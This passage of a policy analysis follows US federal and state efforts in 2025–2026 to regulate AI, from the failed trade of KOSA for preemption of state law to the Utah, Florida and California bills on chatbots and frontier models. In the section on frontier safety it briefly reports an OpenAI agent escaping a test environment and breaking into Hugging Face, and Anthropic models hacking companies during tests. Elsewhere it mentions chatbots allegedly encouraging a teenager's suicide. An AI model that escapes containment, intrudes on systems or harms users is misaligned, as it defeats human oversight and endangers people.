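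Stan probably merged the two. The same article dates the Senate's 99–1 vote to "earlier this year", although it happened in July 2025, so the article is weak evidence for a detail that no other account supports. The difference matters because a three-year pause would have let states try again in 2029, whereas subject-matter preemption would have lasted until Congress changed the law.

The evidence that Meta backed the deal is also weak. Mitchell wrote only that the company had "reportedly dropped its opposition", because it liked the preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, which could move some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. Both reasons fit Meta's known interests, since it was already lobbying for app stores to check ages. However, Mitchell quotes nobody from the company, so the claim is plausible but not established.

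The rumour that Meta no longer opposed KOSA hurt the deal, even unconfirmed. An advocate who had worked on the bill told Mitchell that if Meta no longer opposed it, "it's a KOSA that I wouldn't want". Few senators or parents could judge the preemption clause for themselves, particularly before they had seen a text, so it was easy to go by Meta's attitude instead.

### How each group reacted

Child-safety organisations mostly withheld judgement. Many trusted Blackburn, but some would not endorse the package until they saw its wording on state laws. Others wanted to add the GUARD Act and age checks for pornography sites, and one source thought the age checks would make the package awkward for Democrats to oppose. But all 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee voted against the age-check bill, the SCREEN Act, when it came up by itself in August.

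Bereaved parents were less patient. One told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had left such parents out of the talks, and urged both parties not to restrict what states can do. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that parents from the group ParentsSOS asked the Commerce Committee's leaders in July to take up KOSA unchanged, with its duty of care and its protection for state laws, and without the proposed limits on state AI law.

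KOSA's Democratic sponsors faced a harder choice. Duball had noted in March that Richard Blumenthal and other Democrats might have to explain why they turned down a bill they had sought for years. With 53 Senate seats, Republicans needed at least seven votes from the Democratic side to reach 60, and more if any Republicans opposed the package over states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said he wanted an AI law but saw little time in the calendar to pass one. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer preferred to wait until after an election that Democrats expected to strengthen their position.

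House Republicans were working on other plans. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee responsible for both subjects, wanted AI preemption, but the children's package that the House passed on 29 June contradicted both main points of the deal, since it had no duty of care and let states keep stricter rules. The package won at least two-thirds of the votes cast without the trade.

More than 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ceiling in Guthrie's first version. In July a bipartisan group of 27 attorneys general, led by Florida's James Uthmeier, supported Texas's app store law before the Supreme Court, which allowed Texas to enforce it while the case continued. A federal app store act that preempted state law on the subject could have overridden the law they had just defended.

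Industry was divided too. Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws but said that combining preemption with bills on children's safety and digital replicas "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on all three. Johnson thought each of the other bills had flaws that would hinder innovation. In exchange for freedom from state AI rules, companies would have had to accept a duty of care and new liabilities. These burdens varied by company, and the App Store Accountability Act would have fallen on Apple and Google.

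Free-speech groups objected to the children's bills in the package. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression warned that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it", Stan reported. It feared that KOSA would give the Federal Trade Commission power over lawful speech and that age verification would end anonymous use of the internet. These objections were not new, but the package gave the group more to oppose than either bill alone.

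### The White House meeting of 20 July

On 20 July Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz, whose committee would have had to approve the package. Trump did not endorse it. IAPP, summarising reports by Politico and Punchbowl News, wrote that Cruz doubted it could pass the Senate, although he was later said to be willing to support it. Blackburn said after the meeting that she still hoped to finish "before the end of the year".

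Cruz and Trump each had reason to wait for the other. IAPP thought Cruz needed the administration's approval before he could confidently bring the package to his committee. Trump would have been asking House Republicans to accept a duty of care three weeks after they had passed a bill without one. The two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

Another obstacle, besides the president's hesitation, was that nobody had settled how much state law to override. A wide clause would have pleased the officials who wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but the children's groups and the Democrats needed for 60 votes would probably have rejected it. Narrowing the clause might have kept those Democrats' votes, but it would have left most state AI laws alone, giving the White House little reason to fight House Republicans for it. Trump's endorsement might have won over Cruz and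 helped in the House, but it could not have resolved this conflict over the clause's scope.

### KOSA moves without the trade

Cruz had hoped to consider AI bills in committee on 29 July. He cancelled that session, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 5 August the committee approved KOSA and three other children's bills as separate texts, none of which limited state AI law.

This weakened the trade because, as in Gilbert's example, a senator has reason to accept an unwelcome addition to a popular bill only if the bill is unlikely to pass by itself. In June, KOSA looked unlikely to pass by itself because it had gone more than a year without a committee vote. After 5 August, its supporters could at least hope for a floor vote in a Senate that had once passed it 91–3. Cruz, who was best placed to hold KOSA back until its supporters accepted preemption, had also let it advance.

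The Senate committee vote did not change minds in the House, so the White House still had something to offer. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, described the next stage as a showdown between the chambers over whether platforms should be liable for harm to minors. A president willing to press House Republicans on the duty of care could have asked for preemption in return. But Blackburn no longer needed a large AI package to keep KOSA moving, and adding one would have reopened a text the committee had just approved unanimously.

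### Frontier safety as the new price

The other attempt to preempt state law, Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page June draft of the Great American AI Act, offered safety rules for frontier models (the most capable AI systems) instead of children's bills. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

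In return, for three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how AI models are developed, but kept their laws on how people use them. California would have lost a law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal rules would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce those rules.

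Child safety appeared in this draft only as a power the states would keep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release it, said the draft preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

AI safety groups now objected to the preemption too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed loss of control but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", nearly the same test Cochrane applied to the children's package that month.

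On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill limits preemption to the functions it governs itself, so states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier models. BillTrack50, which summarises bills, says states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. In exchange, the bill regulated developers more strictly than the June draft reportedly had. The largest developers would need continuing assessments by licensed outside verifiers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying a suspension order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

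This too is a form of subject-matter preemption, but it is easier to defend than the preemption in the June deal. The state laws it would displace and the federal rules replacing them address the same danger, so legislators can compare them directly, without having to weigh protection from eating disorders against the loss of a rule on model testing.

Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, which already contained the basic exchange, seven weeks before the first of the summer's security incidents was disclosed. On 21 July, two days before the FRONTIER Act's introduction, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. The incidents probably made the exchange more urgent but didn't prompt it.

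They may have had more influence in the Senate. In September Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have.

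Two of these negotiators were Republicans who might have been expected to resist such powers, and Cruz had written the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost no federal rules in exchange. The draft imposed a "duty of care", the term House Republicans had rejected for children's platforms. By September, at least among the people writing bills, frontier safety had largely replaced child safety as what Congress would offer in exchange for preemption. Aides said the draft built on earlier work by Thune and Klobuchar on AI accountability, so the shift was not entirely a reaction to the summer's events.

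This offer did not win a majority either. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-regulate", and Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax". Later in the month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the president signed a voluntary accord with leading AI executives on 29 September. The accord gave the White House a safety measure to point to without accepting new federal duties, but it left the state laws in force.

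### After the midterms

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the June deal or any of the frontier bills meant to replace state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees in July, with no later action as of September. Like the children's bills, it will expire in early January unless both chambers pass it.

The November elections changed who can make the next offer. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so from January they will decide which bills reach the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has praised Trahan's work on AI but has not said whether he will create a special AI committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

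Trump can still veto what Democrats pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards lighter AI rules. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

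The veto gives the president less leverage over children's bills than over general AI rules. KOSA received 91 Senate votes in 2024, and the House package fell 23 votes short of 290, two-thirds of the full House, with dozens of members not voting. If the chambers agree on one text, it might survive a veto, so its supporters would have little need to accept preemption in exchange for the president's signature. No frontier safety bill has shown that much support. If the White House tries again to trade for limits on state AI law, it will probably get more by offering to sign frontier rules than by offering to sign KOSA.

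States will also have more to defend. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, took full control of six more states, and won attorney general offices in five, including Texas and Ohio. Many of the winners promised new rules on data centres or digital surveillance. Blackburn will also be a governor and, as IAPP noted in July, could sign the kind of state laws that her package would have limited.

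## Utah and Florida bills that joined child protection to wider AI rules

While Congress argued over which state AI laws to override, Republican legislators in Utah and Florida tried to pass new ones. Utah's HB 286 combined a child protection plan with safety rules for developers of frontier models. Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" combined chatbot rules for minors with consumer rules for everyone. Republicans controlled both legislatures, but the White House opposed the bills, and both had failed by the end of April 2026.

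### What HB 286 required

In January, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Each would have to publish a safety plan, and a second one if it ran a popular chatbot.

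| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write one | Every large frontier developer | Those that run a chatbot with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use |
| Risk it covers | A model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A chatbot treating a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress |
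| Reporting incidents | To a state office within 15 days; to police or a public safety agency within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To a state office within 15 days |
| Regular reports to the state | Every three months, on risks from models the company uses internally | None |

The public safety plan covers only disasters in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

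The duty to write a child protection plan applies only when a large frontier developer runs the chatbot itself, so a small company offering a companion chatbot would not need one, however many children used it. The 24-hour reporting rule leaves out child safety incidents, so a company that found its chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide would have 15 days to report it.

In both plans, the developer decides what to promise, and the state can penalise it for breaking the promise. Fiefia defended this approach by citing the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), Fiefia told the House that the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols". If so, HB 286 addressed the right failure,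 and a company in a hurry could just as easily skip its tests for weapons risks. The bill's two halves therefore fit together more naturally than KOSA and limits on state AI law.

The bill would also protect employees who report dangers to the public or to minors. If a frontier developer punished a worker for reporting, the worker could sue for reinstatement, damages and twice the lost pay. Large developers would have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the reporting employee monthly updates.

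The introduced and amended versions of the Utah bill published by the Legislature both set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Press accounts give only one figure or the other. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) gives a cap of $1 million, while KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* mentions fines of up to $3 million. The bill let no one but the attorney general seek these penalties, so it gave parents no new right to sue.

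### How the bill died

A House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). When the bill reached the floor, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means to pause debate, and the House never voted on it.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a memo dated 12 February, is a single sentence stating that the administration is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no reasons and proposes no amendments.

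UPR places the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but the list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the motion to 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo therefore did not cause the pause, although private pressure may have. Axios' *Scoop*, which revealed the memo, reported that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to advance the bill, so those talks probably began around the time the House stopped work on it. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

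Fiefia replied mildly. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that he described the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue". Child-safety campaigners were angrier. About a dozen groups wrote to Utah's legislative leaders, and one of them, the Child First Policy Center, paid for billboards in Salt Lake City telling David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, to stay away from the bill. Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after using online platforms also wrote to state leaders. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* quotes them calling HB 286 "the bare minimum" and reports their complaint that the White House would not discuss the bill's merits.

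Governor Spencer Cox gave the bill less help than the early headlines suggested. A week after the memo, he said that regulation should be left to the states and that he would act against companies selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". But he distinguished such sales from developing a model in competition with China. After the session, he told PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) that he broadly agreed with the federal government and that "some bills even here" had tried to stifle innovation. He did not name HB 286, but its public safety plan concerned model development, which he wanted states to leave alone.

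The House speaker, Mike Schultz, made a similar distinction, telling the Deseret News that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids" and needed more study. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, objected that the bill regulated a general technology instead of a particular product. House leaders sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, and it died when the session ended three days later.

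### Why the promise on child safety did not protect it

The child-safety exemption in the president's December 2025 order did not stop the White House from lobbying against a state bill, and it did not address bills in which child safety was only one part. When Axios asked about HB 286 for *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026), a White House official answered that the administration "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections". That answer is consistent with the memo if one treats HB 286 as a frontier safety bill with a children's section attached.

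There is a good case for treating it that way. If a child-safety clause protected the rest of a bill, any state could shield any AI rule by adding one. Developers also train one model for the whole country, so wherever Utah's requirements were stricter than other states', Utah would set national policy.

The frontier half also dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, which are mainly federal matters. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them. One plausible worry is that a small state office would have received quarterly reports on the risks of unreleased models, and foreign governments would want those reports.

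Fiefia's bill addressed some of these objections. It let companies withhold details from their published plans on national security grounds, and it let the state office accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules were at least as strict. It also closely followed SB 53, California's existing frontier safety law. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary that favours the bill, points out that Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's law closer to California's. Fiefia also started from California's law, but he received a memo calling his bill unfixable.

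That word is the hardest part of the White House's position to defend. The public safety plan and the child protection plan were in separate sections, so legislators could have deleted the first and kept the second with fairly simple redrafting. If the administration objected only to the frontier rules, it could have asked for that change. It may have thought the remaining bill would still regulate frontier developers, or wanted to warn other states. Whatever the reason, the White House tolerated child-safety rules in general but did not help Fiefia save the ones in this bill.

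The possible warning provoked some resistance. In early March, 50 Republican state legislators told Trump they were "deeply concerned" about federal officials pressing states to abandon such bills, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

### The narrower Utah bills

Fiefia had a second AI bill in the same session, HB 438, which was much closer to a stand-alone children's bill. It would have regulated companion chatbots by requiring companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, block content encouraging self-harm, remind minors that they were talking to software and give parents controls. Schultz promised that the House would "for sure" advance it, and the House passed it on 20 February by 68 votes to 1.

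This made it easier to abandon HB 286. Utah legislators who wanted to protect children from chatbots had a separate bill moving quickly through the House with the leadership's support, so they didn't need to accept frontier rules as well.

But the separate bill failed too. The Senate rejected it on 5 March by 12 votes to 15, three short of the 15 it needed, according to the Better Utah Institute. Its Senate sponsor was Cullimore, one of the chamber's most powerful members. By then HB 286 was back in the Rules Committee and only a day of the session remained.

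The best available explanation for the defeat comes from Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), which should be read with some caution because it is an AI-written summary of the Senate's proceedings. Opponents apparently feared that the definition of a companion chatbot would cover tools for education and mental health. The same summary records that senators voted 29–0 that day for changes to Utah's law on age checks in app stores, so they were open to regulating technology to protect children. Cox listed the chatbot bill's failure among his frustrations.

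A deepfake bill from Ariel Defay, another Republican, did better. She proposed requiring large platforms to get a person's consent before their tools created an intimate image of that person, and to disclose where images came from. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) shows that the governor had signed the bill, HB 276, by 24 March. It covered adults as well as children, but it dealt with a specific use of AI, and Defay had worked on it with the state's AI office and industry.

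HB 286 failed because leaders would not let the House vote on it. HB 438 did get votes but failed because of its wording, which separating it from the frontier rules could not have fixed. Utah is therefore not a simple case of a bundle failing while separate bills passed.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Florida's bill had a much more powerful backer, Governor Ron DeSantis. He had spent months urging legislators to limit AI, which put him at odds with Trump. Senator Tom Leek filed the bill, SB 482, in December 2025.

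The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026) begins with twelve rights, including a parent's right to control a child's use of AI and everyone's right to know whether they are talking to a machine. The list is mostly symbolic because, under the bill's terms, it creates no "new or independent rights", and the binding rules are in later sections.

Companion chatbot platforms would need a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. The parent could read every conversation, set daily limits and receive an alert if the child expressed a wish to hurt themselves or someone else. Schools could give AI teaching tools to pupils below sixth grade only in limited circumstances, such as under staff supervision.

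The wider rules applied to everyone. At the start of a conversation and every hour after that, most chatbots would have to tell users they were not human. AI companies could not sell users' personal information unless they had removed identifying details, and advertisers could not use an AI-generated likeness without the person's consent. State and local agencies could not buy AI from companies tied to countries such as China. Unlike HB 286, the bill did not require safety plans for frontier models.

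*DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the bill included fines of up to $50,000 for companies that failed to correct a violation within 45 days. A platform that recklessly gave a minor an account without consent could also owe that minor up to $10,000.

Two Senate committees approved the bill 10–0 and 18–0, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March. The House never voted on the bill, which died there on 13 March according to the Florida Senate's record.

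DeSantis tried again in a special session he had called to redraw congressional districts. On 15 April he added vaccine exemptions and AI to its agenda. The Senate passed a new version, SB 2-D, by 37 votes to 1 on 28 April, but it died in a House subcommittee the next day.

Both times, the House speaker, Daniel Perez, said that the federal government should set AI policy. In March he said the House and the White House were "on the same page", and Caputo notes a report that the administration had contacted him about the bill. In April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Session Won't Include AI, Vaccine Bills* (2026), he also said that nobody had filed the bills before the session started. The Senate had filed its version four days earlier, so he presumably meant that no House member had, which is unsurprising given his opposition.

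Perez's position on AI could instead stem from his quarrel with DeSantis. The two men had long clashed, and relations between the chambers were so bad in March that budget talks had barely progressed. Perez also blocked the governor's vaccine bill, though he had his own objections to it. But spite was probably not his only reason for opposing the AI bill. WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) reports that Sam Garrison, who was in line to succeed Perez as speaker, also wanted Congress to act first.

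Perez said DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children, but he did not offer to pass the chatbot rules if the Senate removed the consumer rules. His argument about federal authority would have applied to both sets of rules. The pairing therefore seems to have mattered less in Florida than in Utah, where leaders objected specifically to the wider AI rules and backed a children's bill instead.

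Erin Grall, a Republican and the only senator to vote against both versions, criticised the bill's child-protection provisions. She said the bill did too little for families, weakened protections for parents and "lulled" them into thinking their children were safe. She also called it "despicable" that an advertisement shared by DeSantis portrayed opponents as sympathisers of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Peter Kyle had used the same tactic against critics of the UK's Online Safety Act.

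A separate Florida bill on companion chatbots, SB 1344, also failed on 13 March, according to Bill Sponsor's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026). Its failure does not settle whether unbundling would have helped, because senators had already passed similar rules in SB 482 and had little reason to take up a second bill. A chatbot bill that reached the House by itself would have been a better test, though Perez's comments suggest that it would have failed there too.

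### Frontier laws in New York and Illinois

Frontier safety rules did become law in states run by Democrats. New York enacted its RAISE Act at the end of 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Lau and colleagues note that Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse the bill.

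Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 appears to have depended on child protection. Model Republic's comparison describes the New York law as closely related to California's SB 53, and says HB 286's main addition to the Californian model was a child protection plan. This suggests that the final RAISE Act had no such plan. The comparison also says the original version of the act was stricter on developers, but doesn't mention children. The evidence for Illinois is thinner. Lau and colleagues discuss SB 315 only as a safety law for the most capable systems, but a brief account could easily omit a minor clause, or one that legislators had dropped from an early draft.

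It is also uncertain how many other states copied Utah's pairing in 2026. Axios reported in February that Republican-led states across the country were pursuing AI transparency measures, but did not say how many included a plan for children. In March it described an Ohio bill on legal personhood for AI, from one of the 50 signatories of the letter to Trump. No clear case has emerged of a state enacting both plans together.

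Fortune (2026) reported that by June states were nevertheless increasingly passing rules on children's chatbots, AI in employment and catastrophic risk, though they had retreated from some broader proposals that governors considered too hard on industry.

### Pairing or party control?

The results so far line up almost perfectly with party.

| Bill | Wider AI rules | Child protection | Party in control | Result |
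|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier safety plans | Separate plan for chatbots | Republican | No House vote |
| Utah HB 438 | Few | Main purpose | Republican | Passed House 68–1, failed in Senate 12–15 |
| Florida SB 482 and SB 2-D | Consumer and privacy rules | Parental consent for chatbots | Republican | Passed Senate twice, no House vote |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier safety rules | None reported | Democratic | Law |
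| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety rules | None reported | Democratic | Law |

The second and third columns are not enough to show that adding child protection to a frontier bill kills it, because the two frontier bills that passed came from states whose leaders had little reason to fear a Republican president's displeasure. To separate the effect of child protection from that of state politics, we would need a frontier bill without a children's section in a state like Utah, or one with such a section in a state like Illinois.

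The White House would very likely have opposed HB 286 even without its child protection provisions. Sacks had already criticised California's law, which had no child protection plan, for adding to a patchwork of state rules. So including the provisions probably did not provoke the opposition, though it did not prevent it either. It did make the bill politically harder to oppose. Without the provisions, few parents would have signed a letter about the security of unreleased models, and the White House would not have had to explain its attitude to child safety.

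Party control is an incomplete explanation too. Republicans controlled both chambers of Florida's legislature, but the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously and the House refused to consider it. The chambers differed in their leadership. In both states, most Republicans who got to vote on a child-safety measure in the House or in committee supported it, and a few leaders decided whether the wider bill went any further. Bundling relies on leaders' control of the agenda, but here they used that control to stop the bundle instead of forcing it through.

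Federal pressure also worked on Democrats. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to withhold broadband money influenced legislators in Virginia, where Democrats controlled both chambers, and that they held back on AI bills that session. A sponsor elsewhere who hoped a children's section would deter federal opposition would have had to consider the possible loss of broadband money as well as the memo.

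Fiefia said after the session that he would keep working with industry to refine HB 286. KSL expected him to return with a narrower bill that met the White House's objections, although the White House has never publicly stated them. A version with only the child protection plan would be the most informative one to try, because the administration could not blame the frontier rules if it opposed that version too.

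## California's separate bills on chatbots and frontier models

Doug Fiefia modelled the frontier safety rules in Utah's HB 286 on a California law, SB 53, and added a plan for protecting children. California's legislators put the two subjects in separate bills. Between 2024 and 2026 they sent Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, two major bills on frontier models and three on companion chatbots, and he could sign or veto each one individually.

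### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, took the first frontier bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) described it as requiring AI developers to test the safety of some of their own models. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, independent audits. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused deaths or serious damage.

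Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured making companies disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener built much of SB 53 on that idea. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

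SB 53's main duties apply to the same large developers that HB 286 later targeted. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours in an emergency, as in HB 286. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

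Wiener left out the shutdown mechanism and the independent audits, so SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It contains no rules on children. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed it that October among many technology laws, including a separate one on companion chatbots.

### The two chatbot bills of 2025

Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's chatbot bill, SB 243, and vetoed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's, AB 1064. Both legislators are Democrats, and each voted for the other's bill. The table draws on the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 243* (2025) and the final analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

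| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Under-18s only |
| Central rule | A company must keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | A company could not offer a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms |
| Which users count as minors | Those the company knows are minors | From 2027, everyone the company had not reasonably determined to be an adult |
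| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Allowed, alongside civil penalties |
| Final votes | Assembly 59–1, Senate 33–3 | Senate 31–6, Assembly 60–8 |
| Governor's decision | Signed, 13 October 2025 | Vetoed, 13 October 2025 |

Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

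AB 1064 listed six kinds of harm. A chatbot could not be foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating; offering unsupervised therapy; encouraging violence or crime; or having sexual conversations with a child. It also could not prioritize agreeing with a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or prioritize keeping the child engaged over the other five rules.

The phrase "not foreseeably capable" made AB 1064 far stricter than SB 243. Developers know that a persistent user can sometimes get a chatbot to break its rules, so a company could have violated the bill even after taking every reasonable precaution. Bauer-Kahan wanted to put that pressure on developers, and *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes her as saying that chatbots released to children should be "safe by design".

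Bauer-Kahan had already narrowed her bill to focus on companion chatbots, dropping several other uses of AI. Three Assembly Republicans who had opposed the earlier version, including Kate Sanchez, voted for the final one.

### Why child-safety groups abandoned SB 243

An earlier version of Padilla's bill was stronger. According to a California Legislature analysis, that version required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive use, and its supporters included Common Sense Media and California's pediatricians. On 4 September 2025, a week before the final votes, Padilla accepted amendments that removed the audits, limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors, and exempted some video games and smart speakers.

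Common Sense Media, the pediatricians and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support within days. In *SB 243 Remove Support*, Haworth (2025) called the weakened bill "little more than value signaling" and warned that it would give parents a false sense of protection. The pediatricians feared that other states would copy it.

The complaint about audits was well founded, because without them the state depends largely on companies' own reports. The complaint about exemptions was weaker, because the exemptions are narrow. SB 243 exempts a video game chatbot only if it discusses just the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. A smart speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user or tends to provoke emotional responses. The bill also kept the right to sue, the provision some companies disliked most.

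Padilla defended the amendments by telling Lima-Strong that the bill would protect nobody unless the governor signed it. Two people briefed on the talks said Newsom's office was consulted on the changes. If so, Padilla had good reason to expect a signature, and Newsom had helped shape the milder of the two bills before choosing between them.

### The lobbying and the veto

Trade groups concentrated on AB 1064. A coalition led by CCIA, which represents large technology companies, argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. It said companies would have to shut out everyone under 18, including students using a chatbot as a tutor. The coalition also suggested that if a seven-year-old asked about Santa Claus, a chatbot would have to choose between accuracy and the child's beliefs. The example shows how hard the bill's accuracy rule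 would have been to apply, although a lawsuit over such an answer is unlikely.

The American Innovators Network, a group of AI start-ups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 in three months on California political adverts, more than two dozen of which attacked AB 1064. Lima-Strong also found that the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two other trade groups, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025. CCIA reported $60,000 and Common Sense Media about $94,000. All these lobbying figures include work on other bills.

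The bill's supporters had advantages too. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported that nearly 70 organisations supported it, and the state attorney general also backed it. The governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, spoke in favour of regulation at an event with Bauer-Kahan.

In his veto message, Newsom described what SB 243 would do for children before explaining his objection. He wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. He called the harms "abhorrent" and promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

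Newsom's main objection was close to the trade groups', which led Common Sense Media to blame a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The sums Lima-Strong found are smaller, but they exclude the busiest months and individual companies' spending. The objection had some merit regardless of who raised it first, because excluding minors would have been the easiest way for companies to comply.

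AB 1064 passed its final vote in each chamber with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. But California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades, so Newsom's veto effectively ended the bill's chances for the year.

### The ballot measures

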